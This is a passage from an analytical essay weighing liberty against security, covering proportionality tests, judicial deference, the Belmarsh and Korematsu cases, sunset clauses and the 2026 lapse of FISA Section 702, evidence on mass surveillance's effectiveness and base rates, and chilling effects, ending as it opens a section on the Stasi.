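The Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis objects to the whole proportionality test. He argues that a right is supposed to protect people even when others would benefit from violating it, but if judges weigh it against public interests, a large enough interest can always win. He also complains that judges who balance ask how intense the interference was instead of whether the government has wronged somebody. His *Total Freedom* attributes the appeal of proportionality mainly to its calming effect on judges who worry about their authority to overrule elected politicians. He thinks the risks outweigh this benefit and courts would be better off without the test.

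The Belmarsh case gives the objection some force. If the government had detained suspects of every nationality and refused to let any of them leave, its policy would have been consistent, and the judges would have had to weigh nine men's liberty against the safety of millions. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has questioned whether it is legitimate at all to trade some people's liberty for other people's security. In Tsakyrakis's view, the first consideration should be that the state was locking people up without proving that they had done anything wrong.

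Madhav Khosla defended proportionality as a standard for reviewing rights in a reply to Tsakyrakis in the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, according to Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*. Alexy answers similar critics that balancing need not be arbitrary, and he illustrates this with a German case about insults. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay DM 12,000. The Constitutional Court considered this a serious restriction of free expression, so only a serious injury to the officer could justify it. Alexy scores a serious restriction or injury as 4 and a moderate one as 2, then divides the restriction's score by the injury's. In the context of a running joke, the first insult was at most a moderate injury, so the result was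 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and the magazine did not have to pay for it. The second was humiliating and therefore serious, so the result was 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and that part of the award could stand.

Damages and insults have no common unit, but Alexy says that judges compare only their importance under the constitution and must defend each grade with public reasons. Rights also become harder to override as the intrusion deepens. On the nine-grade scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub scores 256 against the state. Alexy answers the charge that balancing is arbitrary better than he answers Tsakyrakis. He concedes that people can dispute how serious the first insult was, and the formula cannot settle that dispute. It also doesn't explain why judges should weigh some interests, such as a majority's wish to see an unpopular minority locked up. The absolute rights are the most secure protection against weighing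 such interests because judges do not balance those rights.

Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, notes that other critics complain that balancing gives rights too much force. If almost every law restricts some right, judges can review almost every law. The German constitutional scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde warned that power would pass from parliament to the constitutional court.

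### Deference on security, and its price

Judges limit their own power when they defer to a government, which means accepting its judgment without fully testing it. They have strong reasons to defer on national security. Ministers have secret intelligence and expert staff, they answer to voters, and a judge who wrongly blocks a measure may contribute to many deaths. In a case the Lords decided a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lord Hoffmann wrote that failure in matters of national security could have serious consequences, and that judges should respect ministers' decisions about what threatened it. Three years later, however, he was the one judge in the Belmarsh case who rejected the government's claim of an emergency.

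Alexy's theory includes deference to elected legislators because democracy requires them to make as many of the important decisions as possible. They may therefore choose freely when the two sides tie, and may sometimes act on facts that are only plausible, as they did with cannabis. But the discount for weak evidence still applies. If judges treat a government's plausible claim as reliable, they raise R from 1/2 to 1. For a serious intrusion against a grave danger, this changes the result from 2 to 1, which is a tie, so the measure survives because nobody checked the evidence.

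The U.S. Supreme Court made a mistake of this kind in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). It upheld an order that excluded people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, accepting the army's claim that there was no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. The army removed more than 110,000 people, most of them American citizens. Government lawyers had withheld from the court official reports that contradicted the army's claims of spying, and because of this a federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983. Deference in *Dennis* did similar harm to fewer people. Justice Felix Frankfurter left the balance between speech and security largely to Congress, and the party leaders went to prison. Fornieri, in *Dennis v. United States*, calls Frankfurter's opinion a textbook example of judicial self-restraint.

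Judges can defer to the government on some questions but not others. In the Belmarsh case, most of the Lords accepted the government's assessment of the terrorist threat, which they could not easily check. They then examined whether the government's treatment of British suspects, and of detainees who wanted to leave, was consistent with that assessment, which they could do without secret intelligence.

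## Does giving up liberty buy safety?

Judges who defer to a government on security assume that it has made a sensible trade-off between liberty and safety. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that it usually has. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments should have wide latitude to restrict liberties in an emergency and that courts should not second-guess them.

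### The security-liberty frontier

Their argument uses a graph with liberty on one axis, security on the other, and a dot for every policy a government could adopt. The outermost dots form a frontier, along which a government can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. If its current policy lies inside the frontier, it can improve both at once.

The scores below are invented, but they loosely follow the choices that faced the British government in the Belmarsh case.

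| Policy | Liberty | Security |
|---|---|---|
| No special restrictions | 100 | 40 |
| Curfews and electronic tags for all suspects | 80 | 65 |
| Detention of foreign suspects only | 70 | 60 |
| Detention of all suspects | 60 | 75 |

Detaining only foreigners lies inside the frontier, because curfews and tags for all suspects score higher on both security and liberty. The other three policies are on the frontier. If a point of security is worth as much as a point of liberty, curfews and tags are the best choice, with a total of 145. After an attack, people may value security more. Once a point of security is worth more than two points of liberty, detaining all suspects becomes the best policy, because it provides 10 more points of security than curfews and tags but 20 fewer points of liberty. According to the trade-off thesis, this is how a rational and well-motivated government responds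 to an attack.

Posner and Vermeule think officials make mistakes in quiet times as well as in emergencies, and see no reason to expect that fear makes their choices systematically worse. Fear can also make officials act on a danger they had been ignoring. Judges work slowly and rely on precedents that may not fit a new threat, so they are least useful when the threat is most urgent. Posner and Vermeule conclude that a government may use any legal instrument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

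### Are governments on the frontier?

A court may be able to restore some liberty without reducing security if the government is inside the frontier, but not if it is already on it. Posner and Vermeule accept that officials can sometimes gain one without losing the other, but think advanced democracies "rarely overlook such opportunities."

In *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, Macdonald (2009) finds this too optimistic. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials left 95% of them uninspected. One programme arranged inspections in foreign ports but had no workable plan for the poor countries from which terrorists were most likely to ship a weapon. A port-security programme had accepted applications from 5,000 companies, but inspectors had checked only 597 of them. Macdonald also lists loose nuclear material and chemical plants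 as neglected targets, although guarding them restricts almost nobody's liberty.

Improving security without restricting liberty still costs money, which the graph leaves out. A government with a larger budget can buy more security at the same level of liberty, which moves the whole frontier outward. Some of the neglected opportunities may therefore have been poor value for money, as scanning every container might well be. But a government that restricts liberty to avoid paying for guards should defend the restriction as a way to save money.

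Macdonald's other example is the Belmarsh case, in which he thinks the government could have freed the foreign detainees without reducing security. After the government lost, the prime minister and home secretary stressed that their first responsibility was to protect the nation, and they did not want to be accused of doing too little. Voters may punish a minister for an attack but seldom for detaining somebody needlessly, which gives ministers a motive to keep restrictions that add no security. The legal scholar Oren Gross, in an abstract that Blackman reproduces, adds that people in a violent crisis tend to overvalue security and undervalue liberty, so their errors do not cancel out.

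In *Security and Liberty*, Vermeule (2014) replies that finding policies inside the frontier does not refute the thesis, which always allowed for them. He also says that nobody has proposed another framework that is both clearly specified and really different. He is right on the first point, but allowing for such policies makes the thesis much less useful to a government. A frontier exists for any two things that people want and cannot have in unlimited amounts. The case for deference also requires that real policies usually be close to the frontier. Macdonald's examples count against that claim, though a handful of cases cannot show how common such failures are.

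### Waldron's objections

Before *Terror in the Balance* appeared, Jeremy Waldron questioned the assumption, common after the attacks of September 2001, that a greater danger automatically calls for less liberty. His article "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003) is reprinted in *Civil Rights and Security* (2017).

Waldron, like Tsakyrakis, thinks it is a mistake to trade off rights the way a shopper buys more potatoes when meat becomes expensive, because a right limits what others may demand of someone, however much they would gain. Defenders of the trade-off answer that the victims of terrorism have rights too. Macdonald thinks this only raises the harder question of what to do when rights conflict, which the image of balance is poorly suited to settling. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) later considered whether people can enjoy any rights without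 security.

A driver who obeys a seat-belt law gives up a little freedom and gets the safety in return. In a 2007 essay in The New York Review of Books, Waldron contrasts this with an airline passenger who sees Muslim men praying before a flight and makes a fuss until the airline removes them. She may gain some safety, but the men lose the liberty. After the 2001 attacks, the U.S. Justice Department detained thousands of young men of Arab and Muslim descent and lengthened the time it could hold them before charging or releasing them. David Cole, a law professor, argued in "Their Liberties, Our Security" (2002) that sacrificing foreigners' liberties is tempting because citizens then keep both their security and their freedom. The frontier's liberty axis hides this problem by showing only a total, so a score of 90 could mean a slight restriction on everybody or a ruinous one on a few.

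This objection is weaker against a measure like screening orders for synthetic DNA, which applies to every buyer and guards against a pandemic that would threaten them all. It applies fully to a government that watched or detained people of one nationality because it thought they were more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Waldron also warns that a state with fewer limits on its power can do more harm. On 22 July 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician they had mistaken for a terrorist. In 2002, American officials stopped Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer with no involvement in terrorism, as he changed planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. Both men lost their safety as well as their liberty. An analyst can count such harm as a loss of security or include it in the term N of the basic inequality, so these cases are compatible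 with the trade-off thesis. But officials who estimate the benefits of their own measures have little reason to count it.

The promised safety may also be only symbolic. People want their government to do something after an attack, and a visible restriction can satisfy them whether or not it prevents another attack. Cole and Jules Lobel examined the American government's claims of success in *Less Safe, Less Free* (2007), which The New York Review of Books essay discusses. The Justice Department's website listed more than 150 terrorist threats disrupted, 401 people charged with terrorism-related offences and more than 515 deported. Cole and Lobel argue that investigators must have cleared the deportees of terrorism, since the FBI did not allow suspects to be deported. Many of the charges were for immigration offences or false statements on official forms. Almost all the plots were idle threats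 or early ideas. The closest thing to a real attack was Richard Reid's attempt to light a bomb in his shoe, which a flight attendant stopped.

Cole and Lobel go further and claim that the measures made another attack more likely, because mass detentions alienated communities whose help the police needed and pictures of abused prisoners gave al-Qaeda recruiting material. Waldron is more cautious. He notes that, apart from Reid's failed bomb and the anthrax letters of 2001, nobody had attacked the American homeland in the six years since September 11, which weakens the claim that the government was provoking attacks. But this doesn't prove that the measures worked, because al-Qaeda may not have been trying to attack.

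Waldron does not think the danger was trivial, either, though commentators often compare terrorism with lightning or drowning in the bath. Three attacks on the scale of September 11 would still have spared 99.997% of Americans, yet no society could ignore them. Waldron explains this by treating security as partly a collective good, which lets people deal with one another and plan their lives. A tiny risk to each person therefore does not by itself make a restriction disproportionate. In Shulman and Thornley's case, the individual risk is much higher, at about 1% over a decade.

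Vermeule can accept Waldron's points about state power and symbolic safety, because both are demands for a more honest count of gains and losses. Waldron's complaint about minorities is more damaging, because a government could know exactly where the frontier lies and still not know whether it may take liberty from a few people to make everyone else safer. Whether the objection about rights survives depends on whether a right still holds when respecting it would allow enormous harm.

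### How many lives override a right?

Few philosophers who believe in rights think that governments must respect all of them whatever the consequences. Threshold deontology is the view that violating a right is wrong unless it averts enough harm. Robert Nozick, who defended very strong rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), left open whether people may violate them to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". The legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended a threshold even for the right not to be tortured.

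Below the threshold, this view differs sharply from cost-benefit analysis. Suppose locking up an innocent man would save two lives. A cost-benefit analyst might approve, but a threshold deontologist would refuse, even to save 20 lives or perhaps 2,000. The exact threshold hardly matters in ordinary criminal justice, because the stakes rarely come near it.

Its position can determine whether a measure against catastrophe is justified. Suppose a measure cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points over ten years, as Shulman and Thornley's programme does, but requires detention without trial. In expectation, it would save 181,500 Americans and about 5 million people worldwide, since the event would kill at least 5 billion. The table compares it with a measure certain to prevent one attack like September 11, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

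| Threshold, in lives saved | One attack like September 11 | The 0.1-point cut, counting Americans | The 0.1-point cut, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 100,000 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| 1 million | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| 10 million | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Each of the four thresholds has a rationale that sounds defensible, but nobody has a method for choosing among them. The result also depends on treating a small chance of saving billions like a certainty of saving millions. A threshold could instead apply only when disaster is nearly certain unless the state acts, as when a prisoner knows where a ticking bomb is hidden. No measure against a 1.85% risk would then qualify, however many people it might save. That version protects rights far better, but it is as poorly suited to slow dangers as the American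 imminence rule.

Larry Alexander argued in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) that any threshold for overriding a right is arbitrary. If the threshold is one million lives, a government may not violate a right in order to save 999,999 people, but it may do so to save one million. The law draws arbitrary lines elsewhere, such as the voting age, so arbitrariness alone doesn't rule out a threshold. But the voting age is fixed before an election, while a government that picks a threshold during a crisis already knows which answer it wants. A legislature would do better to set thresholds in advance, or to say which rights may never be overridden. Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), would build thresholds into cost-benefit analysis and make them higher for graver violations, so that a bag search needs much less justification than imprisonment.

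### What people say they would give up

Surveys can also show how much people value liberty. For *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* (2003), Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students whether airports should use profiles that included ethnicity to choose passengers for closer screening, if screening everybody would mean longer queues. Support for profiling rose with the length of the delay it would avoid. Many of the students were evidently willing to give up some equal treatment to save time, although students at one law school are a poor guide to the general public. Those who did not match the profile were also weighing their own time against other people's liberty.

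The evidence from Covid-19 is much broader. In "Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis", Marcella Alsan and colleagues analysed more than 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. They asked about restrictions such as giving up privacy or suspending democratic procedures, and used natural variation and experiments to estimate how much people's fear for their health affected their answers. A one-standard-deviation rise in health insecurity increased willingness to sacrifice liberties by 68% to 83% of the gap between the average Chinese and the average American respondent.

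People with less income or education, and members of racial minorities, were less willing to give up rights than better-off respondents. In a national survey of Americans shortly after the 2001 attacks, Darren Davis and Brian Silver had similarly found that African Americans were much less willing than whites to trade liberty for security, and that people who distrusted the government were reluctant even when they felt threatened. People are apparently less willing to give up rights when they expect to bear the burden themselves.

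Surveys about trading liberty for safety can help a government learn what people will tolerate for themselves at a given moment and level of fear, but not what it may impose on a minority. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000, 950 people would each pay $100 for a detention power that will only affect the other 50, and each of those 50 would want $1,500 to accept it. The majority gains $95,000 and the minority loses $75,000, so the power passes a cost-benefit test, and a poll of the whole group would show 95% support. But none of the 50 has agreed to it, and nobody is going to compensate them.

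### Do emergency powers go away?

A loss of liberty that lasts a year does far less harm than a permanent one. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergency powers tend to outlive the emergency. In his account of twentieth-century America, government expands quickly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would otherwise have been. New agencies acquire supporters, courts create precedents, and the public gets used to the change. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the banks. Employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 and still do. Higgs mainly studied economic power, so his evidence is less direct for privacy or free speech.

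Posner and Vermeule deny that there is a general ratchet. Many restrictions in American history ended. The Sedition Act of 1798 expired in 1801, the right to challenge detention returned after the Civil War, and free speech is far better protected now than before either world war. They also doubt that anyone has identified a mechanism that makes restrictions last but lets new freedoms disappear. If a power does survive, the emergency may have shown that the old law was too weak.

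Restrictions adopted in an emergency sometimes become permanent, but governments also relax or lift them. In 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. Parliament repeatedly renewed or replaced the law until 2000, when it adopted a permanent one. In 2011, however, Britain replaced its control orders on terrorism suspects with somewhat milder restrictions, and Australia and New Zealand have reopened the borders they closed in 2020.

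In "Autocratization by Decree", Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For illustration, if the ordinary chance of erosion in a year were 4%, it would be 7% under a state of emergency. Most emergencies would still end without lasting damage, but an extra three-percentage-point chance of losing a democracy would be a large entry under N.

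It is hard to tell how much of this increase the emergency powers cause. A war or an economic collapse can lead to a state of emergency and also weaken democracy by itself, and a leader who already plans to seize power may declare an emergency as a pretext. Even so, the finding counts against denying the ratchet entirely. It suggests that the danger depends on who holds the powers, and a legislature that grants them for the long term cannot know who that will be.

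### Two decades of sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so it should help keep emergency powers from outlasting the emergency. American surveillance law is a long-running test of this. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2008 it added Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies use American companies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect those foreigners' messages with Americans, which the FBI can search for without a warrant.

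| Power | Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 PATRIOT Act provisions | End of 2005 | After short extensions, made 14 permanent and gave two a new date |
| The remaining two, and a related 2004 power | End of 2009 | Extended them repeatedly, finally until June 2015 |
| The same three | June 2015 | Let them lapse briefly, then renewed them but ended the bulk collection of telephone records |
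| The same three | December 2019 | Extended them for three months, then let them lapse |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years |
| Section 702 | End of 2017 | After a short extension, renewed it until the end of 2023 |
| Section 702 | End of 2023 | After a short extension, renewed it for two years with changes |
| Section 702 | April 2026 | After a short extension, let it lapse on 12 June |

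The early entries support Higgs. When the first deadline arrived, Congress made nearly all of the temporary powers permanent. Sunsets also did little good while legislators lacked information. From 2006 the surveillance court allowed the National Security Agency to collect most Americans' telephone records under one of the PATRIOT Act powers. Congress renewed that power in 2010 and 2011, when most voters and many members of Congress did not know about the programme. It ended the bulk collection only after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed it in 2013.

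Later deadlines had more effect. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes to Section 702, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), and wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The deadline does not explain the whole drop, because the number had already fallen by about half in 2023, after the FBI tightened its own rules. The renewal also widened the range of companies that must hand over data. Supporters and critics still disagree about how to interpret the figures.

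In June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 218 to 198. According to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), 19 Republicans voted against it, some because they wanted a warrant requirement. Democrats who normally support Section 702 opposed the extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, compared giving Pulte access to the data to handing a five-year-old a machine gun. EPIC, a privacy group, blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reform (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

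The collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps existing court authorisations and orders to companies in force until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Himes warned that no court had tested this arrangement, but in 2008 the surveillance court upheld similar wording in the law that preceded Section 702. If Congress does not act before the authorisation runs out, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

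Supporters had warned for years that a lapse would cost lives. Events since June cannot show whether they were right, because the agencies kept the power after the statute lapsed. The delay mainly changed who would negotiate the renewal. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and several supporters want to renew the law before the new members arrive. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes also wants to act before January, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said real reform had never felt so close (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). More than 25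 civil-society groups oppose using the defence bill because it would avoid a separate debate and vote. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal.

Expiry dates have therefore given opponents of these powers leverage more often than they have ended the powers. These dates would have more effect if agencies had to publish evidence of results before each vote, and if authorisations already issued under a statute ended within weeks of its expiry. But Section 702 lapsed partly because of a quarrel over one appointment, which had little to do with whether the law prevents attacks. A DNA-screening law with a sunset clause could also lapse for an unrelated reason, and suppliers might stop checking orders the next day.

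## What does mass surveillance deliver, and what does it cost?

There is little public evidence of how many attacks surveillance stops. Most of it comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-seat American agency whose members and staff can read classified files. The Board has examined two programmes that collected telephone records and found that they delivered almost nothing. It has judged Section 702 much more favourably.

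### Two telephone programmes

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001. Medine (2014), the Board's chairman, explained the programme to Congress in *Statement of David Medine*. Certain telephone companies handed over nearly all their call records, which showed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analysts could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each telephone has been in contact with 100 others, three steps can reach a million numbers.

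The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Otherwise, the records mostly duplicated what the FBI already knew or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The Board recommended closing the programme and said the government should have to show that a power "actually materially enhances security".

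Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed the closure, partly because they gave more weight to what the programme might do in a future emergency. They had a point. A programme that would foil one enormous plot every twenty years on average has about a 70% chance of foiling none in any seven years, so foiling no plots in that time does not prove that it is useless. But the Board's second reason for its verdict was that the FBI could usually get the same information in other ways. If so, the programme adds little even when there is a large plot to foil.

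Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the replacement, the records stayed with the companies, the NSA needed a court order to obtain them, and analysts could follow contacts only two steps from a suspect. This milder measure still collected records on a great many people. The NSA received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to PCLOB, although these totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. The 2018 records came from 14 court orders and covered more than 19 million telephone numbers, an average of about 1.4 million per order.

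The NSA produced 15 intelligence reports from all this between 2015 and 2019, and PCLOB learned that only two had given the FBI information it did not already have. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, the FBI vetted one person after the first report and took no further action. The second gave new information about a telephone number the authorities already knew, and led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The programme cost about $100 million, or $50 million for each of the two leads. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the law. The programme failed partly because people increasingly call and write through apps that leave no ordinary telephone record.

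### Section 702 does better

Section 702 works differently because the agencies must choose each foreign target individually. The target has to be likely to have information about terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation or the international drug trade. There were still a great many targets, 349,823 in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). (ODNI is the office of the director of national intelligence.)

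PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by its staff, concludes that the programme is valuable, as the Board itself did in 2014 and 2023. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on Section 702 information, up from 59% in 2024. The staff also describe specific successes. The information helped European police arrest people planning an attack on a high-profile concert. It revealed that Iranian hackers had been researching a former senior American official, whom the FBI then warned. In 2023 the FBI stopped an American who had picked out infrastructure sites to attack, less than a month after first identifying him.

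These examples are much better evidence than anything the telephone programmes produced, but most of them come from the agencies that want to keep the power. The percentages measure how often analysts used the information, not how often they would have failed without it. An article in the president's briefing counts towards the 63% even if three other sources reported the same thing. The Board's staff, who have seen a classified version of the evidence, believe that the programme supplies things other methods cannot, but outsiders have to take that largely on trust.

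The Board's findings are harder to trust than before, because no quorum voted on its 2026 report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that President Trump had pressed the three Democratic members to resign, which left one Republican. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) reports that a lawsuit over the firing of two members without cause was still before the courts in November.

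The case for collecting foreigners' messages is stronger than the case for searching them for Americans. According to the Board's 2023 findings, compiled by the Brennan Center, a law institute that wants tighter limits, FBI staff had made tens of thousands of improper searches connected with civil unrest between November 2020 and December 2021. The FBI also struggled to give examples in which searching for Americans had been uniquely valuable in a criminal investigation. The 2026 report is more favorable. It finds that such searches helped avert several threats to life, and that 98.5% of them followed the rules in the months after Congress tightened those rules in April 2024.

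However, until early 2025 the FBI also used a filtering tool that searched the data without counting the searches, recording reasons or getting approval. The Brennan Center points out that nobody audited these searches, so the official total of 5,518 for 2024 is too low by an unknown amount and the compliance rate covers only the searches the FBI recorded. The FBI's recorded searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. PCLOB's staff also worry that agents now skip useful searches because they fear the paperwork and the punishment for a mistake.

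### Ninety-nine plotters and 330,000 innocent people

Individual targeting works better than collecting data on everyone, partly because so few people are plotting attacks. Suppose 100 people in a population of 330 million are plotting a catastrophic attack. A detector checks everyone's data, catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It flags 99 plotters and about 330,000 innocent people, so about one flag in 3,300 is right. Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when almost nobody is guilty, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

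If an investigator needs ten hours to clear each person, the false alarms take 3.3 million hours, a year's work for about 1,800 people. The 99 plotters could be anywhere in the queue. The table compares some ways of improving the result.

| What the detector checks | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 99 | 330,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Everybody, with a false-alarm rate ten times lower | 99 | 33,000 | 1 in 330 |
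| Everybody, then a second, independent check that is just as accurate | 98 | 330 | 1 in 4 |
| Only 100,000 buyers of relevant equipment, 50 of them plotters | 49 or 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

The second check helps greatly, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Both may flag a novelist who has spent a month reading about bioterrorism, for example. If the second check wrongly flags a tenth of the first check's false alarms instead of a thousandth, 33,000 innocent people remain under suspicion.

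Narrower targeting also produces a manageable list and leaves the other 329.9 million people alone. But it misses the plotters outside the chosen group, who make up half of all plotters in this example. A government that expects a single successful attack to kill millions may find that intolerable. It could answer the base-rate argument by saying that false alarms do far less harm than a catastrophe. If each false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time and distress, 330,000 of them cost $330 million. At $10 million a life, mass surveillance breaks even if it saves an average of 33 lives a year, which it would do by removing a 1-in-30,000 annual chance of an attack that kills a million people. The calculation changes if the state detains the people it flags, or if its investigators are too busy with false alarms to reach the real plotters. The calculation also leaves out any harm to people who are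 watched but never flagged.

For half its flags to be right when checking everybody, a better AI classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.00003%, some 3,300 times lower than in the example. Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued in "Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining" (2006) that there are too few terrorism cases for software to learn from. Banks, by contrast, can train a fraud detector on thousands of stolen cards, and a mistake only annoys one customer.

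That argument is weaker now, because a language model can interpret a message without training on thousands of similar plots. But its developer would still have trouble showing that it catches 99% of plotters. The developer can get a good estimate of the false alarm rate by running the model on ordinary people's messages, but estimating how many plotters it misses requires real plotters, who are few and have different plans.

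AI may help more with the second check. Vetting 330,000 people with a language model's help would cost about $390,000 instead of $4.6 million at the prices in Acelas and colleagues' experiment with DNA customers, though investigating a suspected terrorist is harder than vetting a DNA customer. But if vetting became this cheap, a lack of staff would no longer stop a government from reading everybody's messages.

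### What people stop reading

People who think someone is watching them may give up lawful speech, reading or association, even if nobody ever flags them. This chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do. Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers a chance to study it, because millions of people learned about existing surveillance at the same time.

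Jonathon Penney, in "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016), compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, which Penney took from a list of terrorism-related words that the U.S. Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison articles about the American security agencies lost far fewer readers.

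The timing and the comparison group are good evidence of a change specific to sensitive subjects, but the size of the effect is less certain. Thirty-two monthly totals is a small sample, and news unrelated to surveillance also sends readers to articles about terrorism. Fighting in Gaza raised interest in Hamas in November 2012, and the Boston Marathon bombing came only two months before the disclosures, so part of the later fall could have been interest returning to normal. The page counts also don't show whether readers were frightened away or found the same facts elsewhere.

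In "Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior", Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. They collected 282 search terms, some from the same government list, and asked people to rate how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the authorities or embarrass them in front of a friend. In an early version of the study, American searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2%. In a later version, which covered the United States and 40 trading partners, searches for terms that were sensitive in both ways fell most. Searches about health also fell, although the surveillance was not aimed at people with embarrassing illnesses.

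A two percent drop in searches is much smaller than Penney's estimate. Google published the relative popularity of searches rather than their number, which makes small changes hard to interpret, and some users may have switched to another search engine. Sören Preibusch's "Privacy Behaviors After Snowden" (2015) found that interest in privacy rose after the disclosures but soon faded, which gives reason to doubt that the reaction lasted. However, Preibusch measured whether people protected themselves, and someone can avoid a subject without installing privacy software.

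A survey and an experiment point the same way as the traffic studies, though each has a weakness. When the writers' association PEN America surveyed 520 American writers in 2013, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance, but worried writers may have been more likely to reply. In an experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet and then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made some participants less willing to express an opinion that they thought most people did not share. Unlike the traffic studies, the experiment used random assignment, but it only measured what people said they would do.

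How strongly people react to surveillance probably depends a good deal on the watcher's power over them. Amy Stevens and colleagues interviewed activists, journalists and others in Zimbabwe for a 2023 study and found people giving up contacts and political work because they feared what the state might do to them. In October 2025 three American unions sued the government over its monitoring of non-citizens' social media, alleging that members had deleted posts and withdrawn from union activity online. The unions are parties to the dispute, so their account is not an independent measurement. Still, people who could lose their right to live in a country would plausibly react more strongly than the average Wikipedia reader.

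There is decent evidence that surveillance discourages some lawful reading and speech, but these studies do not measure F, the lost freedom in the basic inequality. When surveillance deters someone from reading an encyclopaedia article, society usually loses very little, but it loses a great deal if that reader would have exposed a scandal.

### The Stasi's long shadow

The best evidence of economic harm comes from East Germany, a dictatorship of some 16 million people. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and nearly 190,000 informers. "The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance" (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) studied how this surveillance affected people after the state collapsed.

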